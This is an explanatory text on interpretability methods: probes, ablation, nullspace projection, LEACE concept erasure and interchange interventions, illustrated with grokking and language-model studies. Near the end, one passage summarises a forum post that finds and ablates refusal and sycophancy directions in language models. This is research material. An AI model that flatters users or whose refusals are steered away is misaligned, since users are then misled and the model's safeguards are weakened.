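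In modular addition, the network takes two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. If p is 113, the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. The experimenter knows the rule and can label every possible input, including those left out of training. A network that has only memorised its training pairs can't answer the others, so the rise in test accuracy shows when the network starts to follow the rule.

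### Separating the activations from the final readout

The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so the whole network can be written as

f(x) = Wφ(x),

where φ(x) is the activation just before the last layer and W has one row of weights for each answer. The network picks the answer with the highest score. To find out what φ(x) makes readable, the experimenter freezes it and fits a fresh linear probe in place of W. If the probe beats the network on new examples, the activations separate the answers along directions that W does not use well.

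Suppose y = ±1 is the correct answer and φ(x) has two entries. The first is 0.2y. The second is a memorised answer, which equals y on training examples but is +1 or −1 at random on new ones. If W adds the two entries, the network gets every training example right but only half of the new ones, because the second entry always outweighs the first. A probe that used only the first entry would be right every time.

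The examples used for fitting determine whether the experimenter finds that probe. Both entries predict y perfectly on the training examples, so a ridge probe fitted on them gives more weight to the larger, memorised entry and fails on new examples, as the network does. A probe fitted on some of the new examples and tested on the rest would use the first entry. However, it would be fitted with labels the network was never trained on, so its success would show that the answer is readable, but not that the network could have learned the same readout from its own training data.

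### Whether the activations improve during the plateau

Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed that grokking is a late switch from lazy to rich learning. The readout first fits the training data using nearly fixed features in φ, and the network generalises once those features reorganise. Kumar and colleagues developed this theory for a two-layer network learning a polynomial. On a strict reading, the rule should hardly become easier to read from the activations until test accuracy starts to rise.

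In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction on three tasks. They used multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks) and, where applicable, transformers.

- In modular addition, p was 113, so there were 113 possible answers.
- In permutation composition, the network had to combine two reorderings of five objects, with 120 possible answers.
- In sparse parity, the input was 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer depended on the product of three of them.

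They measured progress with the critical dimension. They projected the activations onto random subspaces and checked whether a linear classifier could still separate the answers. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time, so a low value means the separation survives the loss of most directions. It can keep falling after a probe reaches 100 per cent accuracy. For instance, if two classes are far apart along one axis but both spread widely along another, the best probe separates them perfectly, but most random projections mix them. Reducing the spread lowers the critical dimension without changing the probe's accuracy.

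In every combination of task and architecture, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy began to rise. By then, it had completed between 20 and 80 per cent of its total fall on training examples and between 5 and 50 per cent on test examples, averaged over three seeds. Chou and colleagues conclude that the activations improve slowly throughout training, with no late switch.

The test figures are better evidence, because memorisation can also make training examples with the same answer more alike. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found that training examples with the same answer began to cluster in a transformer learning modular arithmetic while it was still memorising. The test results vary a great deal between settings. Where only 5 per cent of the fall came early, the strict version of the late-switch account is nearly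 right.

A sudden rise in accuracy is not evidence of a sudden change in the activations. Suppose that on new examples memorisation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of 113 scores, and the rule adds g to the correct one. Accuracy is about 1 per cent when g = 0, 8 per cent when g = 1, 31 per cent when g = 2, 66 per cent when g = 3 and 91 per cent when g = 4. If g grows from 0 to 4 at a constant rate, accuracy barely moves for the first quarter of that time and then climbs steeply.

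Chou and colleagues also argue that the readout favours training examples before generalisation begins. They score how well the similarities between activations match the labels, and the score is high when examples with the same answer have similar activations. During the plateau, this score was higher for training examples than for test examples, and the gap shrank as the network generalised. The gap was much smaller in networks that did not grok. However, the formula for the score contains φ and the labels but not W. The gap therefore shows that the activations themselves are better organised for training examples, so at least part of the memorisation happens before the readout.

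Chou and colleagues' method is more persuasive in a case where delayed generalisation was an artefact. Liu and colleagues had reported grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. When Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment, the accuracy of a fresh probe fell during the plateau and the critical dimension rose, so training was making the activations worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the readout was overfitted. With ordinary initial weights and more data, both problems and the delay disappeared. Without the probe, an experimenter could have mistaken the delayed generalisation for the slow discovery of a rule.

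### Measures built from the known rule

An experimenter who already knows the rule can use a more specific test than a probe. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed splitting a network's output into a part that follows the rule and a remainder. When the task is to add a and b modulo p, the first part consists of waves such as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where c is a possible answer and k is a whole number. Each wave is highest when c is the correct answer, and a network can compute it by placing numbers around a circle. Keeping only the waves and measuring the loss on test examples shows whether the rule already supports correct answers. To find out how much the network can do by memorisation, the experimenter removes the waves and measures the loss on training examples.

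Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted the method to a simpler task. The network sees two numbers i and j between 0 and 47 and decides whether both are even or both odd. Let L be the network's score for a pair, with positive scores meaning "same parity", and let s be +1 for pairs that match and −1 for pairs that do not. The strength of the rule in the output is the average of sL over all 2,304 pairs,

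β = mean(sL).

The part of the score that follows the rule is βs. The version that keeps only this part is the mean score plus βs, and the version with the rule removed is L − βs. The table shows an invented example with four pairs, where the mean score is 1 and β is (3 + 1 − 0 + 2)/4 = 1.5.

| Pair | s | Network's score | Rule kept | Rule removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
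| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The network's full output doesn't clearly favor either answer for (1, 0), but the rule's part of that output is correct for all four pairs. The scores in the last column depend only on the second number, so they don't indicate whether the parities match.

If the rule developed steadily while memorised answers masked it, the loss with only the rule kept should fall well before the ordinary test loss. In Lin and Wang's four runs, it fell only about 50 epochs earlier, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They took measurements every 25 epochs, so this lead is about two measurements in a plateau lasting thousands of epochs. They also looked for the rule in the last hidden layer by calculating how much of the variation in its activations followed the same-parity pattern. This share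 stayed near zero until about the time the network generalised.

A probe can succeed on a direction that holds very little variance, so the answer may have been readable even when its share was near zero. Lin and Wang did not fit a probe, so their result shows only that the pattern was weak. They note that earlier work found internal progress before generalisation in modular addition and sparse parity, so whether such measures give advance warning seems to depend on the task.

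### Other early signals

Lin and Wang did find an earlier signal by temporarily changing weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They raised or lowered it for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent relation to the shift in timing. Later in the plateau, stronger weight decay reliably made the network generalise sooner, and weaker weight decay made it generalise later. In one run, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. Test accuracy reached 95 per cent at epoch 9,625.

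The pattern recurred across 70 runs on three tasks, with 239,260 disturbed copies. But Lin and Wang selected 54 of these runs for having a long plateau and a sharp rise. For the parity-matching task, 105 of 1,000 runs met their criteria, and they used the first 30. For sparse parity, 24 of 508 runs met the criteria. They did not select the 16 modular-addition runs this way. The signal also measures how training responds to weight decay, not what the activations represent, so it can't establish when the rule became readable.

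*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) used a passive measure closer to a probe. Using held-out examples in the layer before the output, it divides the average squared distance between the centres of different answers by the average squared distance of examples from their own centre. The measure signals a change when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In all eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the signal came before the network reached 95 per cent test accuracy, by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation 250). The size of the weights, another proposed signal, changed about 450 steps too late.

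Part of this lead comes from the choice of 95 per cent. In a separate experiment with five runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the flag and got 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 per cent, where chance is about 1 per cent. The network's behaviour had therefore begun to change by then in every run, possibly before the flag.

In some runs, the flag did not go up before the network generalised. When Golwala trained on 40 per cent of all pairs instead of 30, the flag went up 500 steps after generalisation, and with 50 per cent it went up at the same step. Golwala attributes this to the activations and the answers improving together when data are plentiful. But the flag cannot go up before step 3,100, because the baseline comes from step 3,000 and measurements are 100 steps apart. The network generalised at step 3,000 in one of these runs and step 3,100 in the other, so the two runs cannot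 show whether the activations changed first.

The ratio's longest lead, 14,800 steps, came from a single run on permutation composition. The weight-size signal led by 12,600 steps in that run, so the ratio was 2,200 steps ahead of it. Golwala puts the gap at about 7,000 steps, apparently by mistaking the other signals' lead times for the steps at which they occurred.

Even a reliable early signal need not cause generalisation. Han and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, while discouraging activations for images of the same class from clustering. The networks generalised as well as they did without this constraint, so clustering can precede generalisation in one task without being necessary for it in another.

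### Reading the answer and reading the rule

All the readability measures so far in this section use the correct answer as their label. A probe cannot read the rule itself in these tasks, because a probe needs a label that varies and every example follows the same rule. It can read only the answer or an intermediate variable that the network might compute on the way. In parity matching, the answer is whether i and j have the same parity, and whether i is even is an intermediate variable. A network could represent both parities clearly long before combining them. Lin and Wang's analysis of the hidden layer includes patterns for the separate parities, but they report only the pattern for the match.

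The distinction is sharper in the colour-or-shape task, where the rule r is a setting that varies. A probe may read r even from a network with random weights, so finding that r is readable before the network follows it may be trivial. The correct answer to a red square depends on both r and the stimulus, so reading it from a late layer shows that the network has combined them. An experimenter should plot at least three curves across checkpoints, all on red squares and blue circles: the probe's accuracy for r compared with the untrained baseline, the probe's accuracy for the correct answer, and the network's own accuracy. If the probe's accuracy for r rises long before its accuracy for the correct answer, the network has the setting but has not yet learned to apply it. If the correct answer becomes readable before the network's own accuracy rises, the delay is nearer the output.

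### Dating both in language models

Results from these small tasks may not apply to language models, which are not usually trained on the same few hundred examples thousands of times. Several groups have measured both readability and behaviour on the same language-model checkpoints.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, a probe on the final activation could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by training step 512 of 143,000, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Prompts with the same noun never appeared in both the probe's training and test sets, and a probe on the prompt's tokens alone stayed near chance, so neither repeated nouns nor surface features explain the result.

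One possible reason for the gap is that W is also still learning. For two verbs, the model's preference depends only on the sign of

(w_are − w_is)·φ(x),

so it can use subject number only if that information lies partly along the difference between two rows of W. He and colleagues tested this by combining activations from one checkpoint with W from another. For ordinary text, a later W helped. In the 1-billion-parameter model, W from step 1,000 reduced the prediction loss on activations from step 256 by 1.50 nats (about 2.2 bits). But for subject number in the larger model at step 512, even the best W from any intermediate checkpoint performed at chance. A slow readout is therefore not a full explanation. The activations may still have had to change, or the model's internal coordinates may have rotated so far that a later W no longer fitted them.

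He and colleagues also trained four small models, three of which differed only in how fast W learned. The label was how common the next word is. The gap between the probe and the model's own predictions closed by step 1,024 at the normal learning rate and at four times that rate, but not until step 2,048 at a quarter of it. This is limited evidence, with only one run per rate, but it suggests that when a model starts to express something depends partly on a training setting unrelated to the rule.

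The gap between readability and behaviour does not always close during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha counted how often a probe was right when Pythia-1.4B gave the wrong label for an item in its prompt. At step 1,000, the model made 330 errors in 400 trials, and the probe was right on 75 of those errors. By the end of training, the model made 272 errors, and the probe was right on 225. Readability improved far more than behaviour, although the layer chosen for the probe also changed between checkpoints.

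They also explain why such a gap does not prove that the last layer discards the information. Suppose the answer Z is 0 or 1, the final activation is Z itself, and the scores for the two answers are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the activation gets every one of the model's errors right, but so does a probe on the scores, because the second score is −2 when Z = 0 and −1 when Z = 1. The scores therefore retain the information, but comparing them gives the wrong answer when Z = 1.

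Fitting one decoder to the final activation and another to the scores tests whether the last layer loses information. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with 193 errors from the final checkpoint. The activation decoder was right 14 per cent of the time and the score decoder 18 per cent, and their losses did not differ detectably. Both accuracies are close to the 17 per cent baseline for guessing, and the decoders had only 20 training examples per label. The comparison therefore does not show that the last layer loses information, but it is too weak to rule that out.

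The largest gap comes from a different kind of task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, added a large artificial vector to its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model identified it 11.1 per cent of the time, which is chance. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

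Some of this readability exists without training, since the same probe scored 37.2 per cent on random weights, against 11.3 per cent with shuffled labels. The size of the gap also depends on the set-up. Rubin and colleagues chose their main setting after a wider search, and when they added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7 per cent. Because the experimenters added the vector themselves, the result concerns a signal passing through the network and not a rule the network learned.

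The comparison also gave the probe an advantage. It learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had to work out from the prompt what the question meant. An early checkpoint might fail because it cannot yet follow any question of this form. Putting solved examples in the prompt would reduce the probe's advantage, and so would asking an easier question in the same format, such as which sentence mentions a dog. If the model fails that too, its wrong answers about the altered sentence are weak evidence of when it began to use the information.

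## Removing the direction to test whether the network needs it

If a network uses the rule stored at some layer, removing the rule from that layer should change its answers. The usual test is single-direction ablation. The experimenter removes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction, then lets the later layers run on what is left. For a unit vector w, the altered activation is

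h' = h − (h·w)w.

The activation (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) has position 0.7 along the earlier probe direction, (2, 1, −2)/3. Subtracting 0.7 times the direction leaves (0.53, 0.27, 0.67), whose position is 0. The same procedure moves every other activation to position 0, so the probe gives the same reading under both rules. Experimenters usually take a large drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that the network needs the rule, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

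### Why the rule can survive the removal

Both conclusions assume that the rule is no longer in the layer. Yuhang Jiang tested this in *Refit the Probe* by fitting a new probe to the altered activations. The networks had four layers and came in five types, including transformers and Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. In one task, the network read a string of zeros and ones and reported at each step whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (its parity). In Mamba's last layer, a probe read the parity with an accuracy of 0.987 before the removal, and a refitted probe reached 0.988 afterwards. Across three tasks, five network types and four random seeds, the refitted probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

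Suppose, for example, that a layer stores a variable y = ±1 twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first entry has the direction (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second entry. The network fails if the next layer reads the first entry and is unaffected if it reads the second, although y is still in the layer in both cases.

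Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the network needs the variable. The argument is stronger for small drops. In the example, a network that fails after losing the first entry does depend on y, since that entry contains nothing else. In a real network, the direction may also contain other variables, so a large drop shows only that the network uses something along it, which may not be the rule.

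### Removing directions until no probe works

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection, which removes directions repeatedly. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this method into a test of whether a network uses a property. For a two-valued rule, the whole procedure works as follows.

1. Fit a linear probe for the rule and remove its direction from all the activations.
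2. Fit a new probe to the altered activations and remove its direction too.
3. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common label.
4. Run the network again, removing the subspace spanned by all these directions, and measure how its answers change.
5. Repeat step 4 with the same number of random directions.

The random directions are necessary because removing many directions can harm a network even if none of them is related to the rule.

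Elazar and colleagues applied the test to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT identified correctly when the words were visible in the input.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Before | After | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
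| Type of named entity | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe was 85 per cent accurate at telling whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common label. Yet removing this property did not reduce BERT's accuracy when the word was visible. When the word was hidden and BERT had to guess it, the same removal lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. Whether a network needs a property can therefore depend on the task.

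The test is unreliable in the last row. BERT's layers have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing the same number of random directions does nearly as much harm. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the altered model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing those directions also removed other information.

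### How Jiang's results changed

Jiang applied the iterative method to the small networks, whose layers had 128 entries, and stopped after 100 directions if a probe still worked. The results give the share of above-chance accuracy that a network lost:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

If accuracy falls from 98 to 60 per cent and chance is 50, the relative drop is 38/48, or 79 per cent.

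On parity and a task that required the network to combine reorderings of three objects, removing a single direction gave relative drops of 0 to 4.9 per cent. Removing the whole subspace gave drops of 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size gave drops of at most 3.9 per cent. However, an appendix reports single-direction drops on parity of 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer, which conflicts with the range of 0 to 4.9 per cent. The difference between removing one direction and removing the whole subspace may therefore be smaller than it appears.

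The variable Jiang removed was also the correct answer to the task. In eight of the ten combinations, Jiang removed it at the last layer, just before the network produced its output. A network that loses the answer at that point will almost certainly fail. The large drops therefore show that the small drops from removing single directions were misleading, but they are little evidence of which variables the network uses to work out the answer.

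Many of the removals were also incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations across all three tasks, some runs reached the limit of 100 directions. In the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, a new probe could still read parity with 86 per cent accuracy, even though the network had lost 97 per cent of its above-chance performance. By Jiang's standard, that drop does not show that the network needs parity, because parity was still readable. Mamba-2, a newer version of Mamba, provides clearer evidence. After an average of 66 directions were removed, a new probe was close to chance at 51.7 per cent, and the network had again lost 97 per cent of its above-chance performance. Removing random subspaces of the same size did not reduce performance.

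In one run, after Jiang removed 23 directions from a Mamba network, a new probe read parity with 51.4 per cent accuracy, but the network still solved the task. Parity must have survived in a form that the probe could not read. The normalisation step before the output is not linear, so it may have made that information usable.

The third task was to report how deeply nested a bracket was. Every network reached the limit of 100 directions, and removing random subspaces of that size caused losses of 31 to 64 per cent. Jiang therefore also compared the networks after removing 32 directions. The transformer lost 83 per cent, but 4 per cent when the directions were random.

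Jiang also tested two larger pretrained models with 768 entries per layer, after fine-tuning them on the same tasks. With up to 256 directions removed, Pythia-160M lost 71 per cent on parity and Mamba-130M lost 89 per cent. Removing random subspaces led to losses of only 2.4 and 1.3 per cent. These figures are averages over four seeds, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for Pythia. Only 4 of the 16 runs on parity and brackets fell to chance.

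### Erasing the rule in one step

Iterative removal takes out many directions because each probe's direction may miss much of the difference between the two rules. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved a simpler condition for erasure: linear probes can do no better than a constant guess, in expected loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

If the two rules have the same mean activation, any linear probe has the same average output under both. With a convex loss, such as logistic loss, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that average output, so the probe can't do better than always giving that output. Now suppose the means differ, the rules are equally common, and the probe starts with zero weights. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is −(μ₊ − μ₋)/4, so a small step along the mean difference gives the probe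 a lower loss than a constant guess.

For a two-valued rule, removing the mean-difference direction always makes the two means equal. In the example h = (y, y), the means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so this direction is w = (1, 1)/√2. Then h·w = √2 y, and

h' = (y, y) − √2 y · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0).

One step is enough to erase y, but an iterative method that starts with the first entry needs two, even though all the activations lie on a single line. The number of directions this method removes is therefore not the dimension of the rule's representation.

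The extra steps are needed because the probe's direction differs from that of the mean difference. If the angle between them is θ, removing the probe's direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the mean difference's length. At 60°, 87 per cent remains, which is often enough for a new probe to work.

Several researchers have inferred too much from the number of steps the iterative method takes. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in a set of word vectors. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed gender from the same vectors with one mean-difference projection, where the iterative method needed 10 to 15. The extra projections also improved some other measures of the word vectors, but adding random projections after the single one had the same effect. Because removing 256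 directions was often not enough to remove parity, Jiang suggests that wider layers store it more redundantly. But parity has two values, so removing one direction would have made the means of the two classes equal on the data used to find that direction.

The choice of removal method can change the conclusion about a network. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, one layer at a time. The iterative method removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while their own method removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three removal methods on three properties. For two of the properties, removing random directions harmed the model more than the iterative method did, so those results gave no evidence that the model used the property.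 The other two methods did not have this problem.

### How LEACE limits the damage

Removing the mean-difference direction can also remove other variables that lie along it. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, as measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, and the matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects the rescaled activations onto the directions that covary with the rule, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting μ keeps the average activation unchanged, whereas ordinary ablation sets every activation's position along the direction to 0, which may be far from its usual range.

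For a two-valued rule, the formula simplifies if the covariance matrix Σ is invertible. As before, let c be the covariance of the activation with the rule and let w = Σ⁻¹c be the least-squares weights. Then

h' = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·c)] c.

LEACE therefore measures the rule with the probe's weights but subtracts it along the mean difference. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the weights are a filter and the mean difference is a pattern. Their two-channel example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the activation is (r + d, d), where d is an unrelated disturbance with a mean of zero.

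| Removal | What is left | Can a linear probe still read r? |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2 | (r/2 + d, r/2 + d) | Yes, if d is small |
| The mean-difference direction, (1, 0) | (0, d) | No |
| LEACE | (d, d) | No |

Removing the probe's direction halves the size of the rule, r, in the first channel and adds r to the second. If d is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, a new probe would still read the rule correctly 99 per cent of the time. Removing the mean-difference direction erases the rule but also deletes d from the first channel, which would harm a later layer that reads d there. LEACE removes r and leaves d intact.

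### When the rule varies with another property

The rule may still be readable in some way even when the means are equal. Suppose a layer holds the rule r and the colour s in separate entries, h = (r, s), and 80 per cent of items are red under the colour rule, while 80 per cent are blue under the shape rule. LEACE then sets the first entry to zero and changes the second to s − 0.6r.

| Rule | Colour | Share of examples | Second entry after LEACE |
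|---|---|---|---|
| r = +1 | red | 40% | 0.4 |
| r = +1 | blue | 10% | −1.6 |
| r = −1 | red | 10% | 1.6 |
| r = −1 | blue | 40% | −0.4 |

The entry now has a mean of 0 under both rules, so no linear probe can achieve a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. Accuracy is not a convex loss, however, and guessing r = +1 whenever the entry is positive is still right 80 per cent of the time. Among red items, the entry still separates the two rules perfectly, with values of 0.4 and 1.6. The erasure has also weakened the colour signal, reducing the difference between the average red and blue items from 2 to 1.28. If the network then makes more mistakes, the experimenter can't tell whether losing the rule or weakening the colour signal caused them.

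In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), He, Li and colleagues proved that this conflict is general for two correlated two-valued variables. An eraser that makes one variable linearly unreadable overall must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the first readable within the groups the other defines. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of facial attributes in four image models. Some information remained readable within groups in all four models, and the overall score became a worse guide to it as the correlation grew. Their alternative makes the means equal within each group. In this example, a single projection would erase the rule both among red items and among blue items.

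A balanced design avoids the conflict, because r and s are then uncorrelated and LEACE leaves s intact. Iterative methods can still cause damage, because they remove whatever direction the probe has learned. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) set up conditions that strongly favoured learning only the intended property, but their probe still gave some weight to other features.

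### Nonlinear traces and later recovery

A linear eraser leaves nonlinear information in place. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent. In the earlier example where the rule is the product of two entries, r = ab, the class means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and a later layer can still compute the product.

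Later layers can also recover a property from information that the removal did not reach. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points of accuracy. In the colour-or-shape task, erasing the rule at the item's position may have little effect if a later layer can read it again from the cue's position.

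To prevent such recovery, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer. They worked from the first layer to the last, fitting each eraser to activations that the previous erasers had altered. In LLaMA-7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. They concluded that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

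The Pythia results suggest that losing part-of-speech information caused only some of the harm. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the erasures raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, although predicting each token from its overall frequency alone would give 2.66. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than this frequency baseline. A model that merely lacked part-of-speech information could still use word frequencies, so the repeated erasures probably also produced activations unlike any the later layers had learned to handle.

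### The order of the checks

The experimenter should first confirm that the probe is fitted to the same activations that the removal alters. Jiang found that this is easy to get wrong. A Mamba block returns its own output separately from the running total it received, so an experimenter who stores only the total gets activations from one block too early. In Pythia, the last saved activations come after a final normalisation step, while removal usually alters the activations before that step. Because an earlier version of Jiang's analysis fitted the probe to one set of activations and altered another, it suggested that no layer of the pretrained Mamba was sensitive to removal.

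Repeating the removal at every layer is also useful, because the layer with the best probe score may not be the one where removal has the largest effect. On the bracket task, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0 per cent. Removing one direction reduced performance by 0.7 per cent at that layer and by 46 per cent four layers earlier.

The second check is to refit the probe on examples that were not used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe fitted to LEACE's own training data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that score provides no evidence about new examples. The experimenter should refit the probe separately on red and blue items and also try a nonlinear probe. If any of these probes recovers the rule, a small drop in the network's accuracy does not show whether the network needs it.

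An informal forum post from 2026, which tests refusal and sycophancy directions in a few language models, shows why refitting matters. Most of the directions could be used to detect and steer the behaviour, but removing them did not always reduce it, though the study is too small to establish how often this happens. In Gemma-2, removing the mean-difference direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The author suggests that this direction mostly contained a confound, so removing it left the real direction largely intact. But removing the mean difference makes the class means equal, so the classes no longer differ on average along any direction, at least on the activations used to fit it. The author removed the direction at every position in the text, where the means may not be equal, and does not report refitting a probe. The post also proposes a cosine threshold for predicting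 when removal will work, but the author chose it using the same results.

The third check compares the removal with a matched control. For single directions, Jiang removed random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's direction, which lowered performance by at most 0.4 per cent. Variance also helps to explain some null results. In Mamba-130M, activations varied no more along the probe's parity direction than along a random one, and removing the parity direction lowered performance by only 0.02 per cent, even though removing the larger subspace lowered it by 89 per cent.

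Random subspaces are a weaker control than they seem, because removing one rarely removes any particular variable completely. Removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer leaves on average 22 per cent of the squared length of any given direction, so later layers may still be able to read a variable stored along it. A stricter control applies the same erasure to labels that the task does not require the network to use. In the colour-or-shape task, the regrouped cue wordings described earlier would provide such labels.

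The network's behaviour is informative only then. The experimenter should measure accuracy separately on items where the two rules agree and items where they disagree. If the network has lost only the information about which rule applies, it should still answer correctly for red circles and blue squares. For red squares and blue circles, accuracy should fall to about 50 per cent, whether the network guesses or always follows one rule. If accuracy falls on both kinds of item, the removal has probably damaged something else. Even when accuracy falls only where the rules disagree, the test uses activations that carry no value for the rule, which may never have occurred in training. A further test is therefore to replace the value for one rule with the value for the other.

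## Changing the rule's value inside the network

Switching the network to the other rule's value is a stricter test than erasing the rule, because every item then has a specific expected answer. If the network uses a direction that represents the rule, changing the value along that direction from "report colour" to "report shape" should change the answers for red squares and blue circles but not for red circles and blue squares.

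### Swapping one coordinate

In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from a second input. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, and records their activations h_b and h_s at the same layer and position. For a unit vector u, the altered activation is

h' = h_b + (u·h_s − u·h_b)u.

The later layers then run on h', which has the source's position along u and matches the base in every direction orthogonal to u.

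Suppose the base is a red square under the colour rule, with the activation (1.0, 0.5, 0.2), and the source is a blue circle under the shape rule, with the activation (−0.6, 0.5, 0.4). Their positions along the probe direction (2, 1, −2)/3 are 0.7 and −0.5, so

h' = (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) − 1.2 × (2, 1, −2)/3 = (0.2, 0.1, 1.0).

The correct answer is "left" for both inputs, because the base is red and the source is a circle. The shape rule would give "right" for the base, which is a red square. Pairs like this one therefore distinguish an intervention that changes the rule, which should produce "right", from one that only copies the source's answer, which would leave the network at "left".

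Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs for which the altered network gives the predicted answer. If all four items are equally common as bases and the source always has the other rule, an intervention that does nothing scores 50 per cent, because changing the rule should not change the answer for red circles and blue squares. The same intervention scores 0 on red squares and blue circles, so the experimenter should report the two kinds of item separately.

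### What a separate axis predicts

Swapping the colour coordinate as well gives a two-by-two test. The table shows the expected results if rule and colour have separate axes and the network uses both.

| Coordinate taken from the source | Rule that the answers follow | Colour reported under the colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The source's rule | The base item's colour |
| Colour | The base's rule | The source item's colour |

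For a red square under the shape rule, replacing the shape rule with the colour rule should change the answer from "right" to "left", the correct answer for red. Replacing red with blue should leave the answer at "right", since colour is irrelevant under the shape rule. Under the colour rule, replacing red with blue should change the answer from "left" to "right".

A direction that mixes the rule with colour fails this test. Suppose the activation is (r, s), where r encodes the rule and s the colour, and the experimenter uses u = (0.8, 0.6). The base is a red item under the colour rule, (1, 1), and the source is a red item under the shape rule, (−1, 1). Their positions along u are 1.4 and −0.2, so replacing the base's position with the source's gives (−0.28, 0.04). The rule value has moved only to −0.28 instead of −1, and the colour value has dropped from 1 to nearly 0 even though both items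 were red.

### Steering by adding a vector

Steering adds the same vector to every activation:

h' = h + βu.

With β = −1.2, the red square's activation in the first example moves from 0.7 to −0.5, as it did in the interchange. But an activation already at −0.5 moves to −1.7, which may be outside the range that the later layers normally receive. Steering needs no source input, so it is convenient for controlling a model, but it is a weaker test than the interchange of what a direction represents, because a large enough β will usually change the output in some way.

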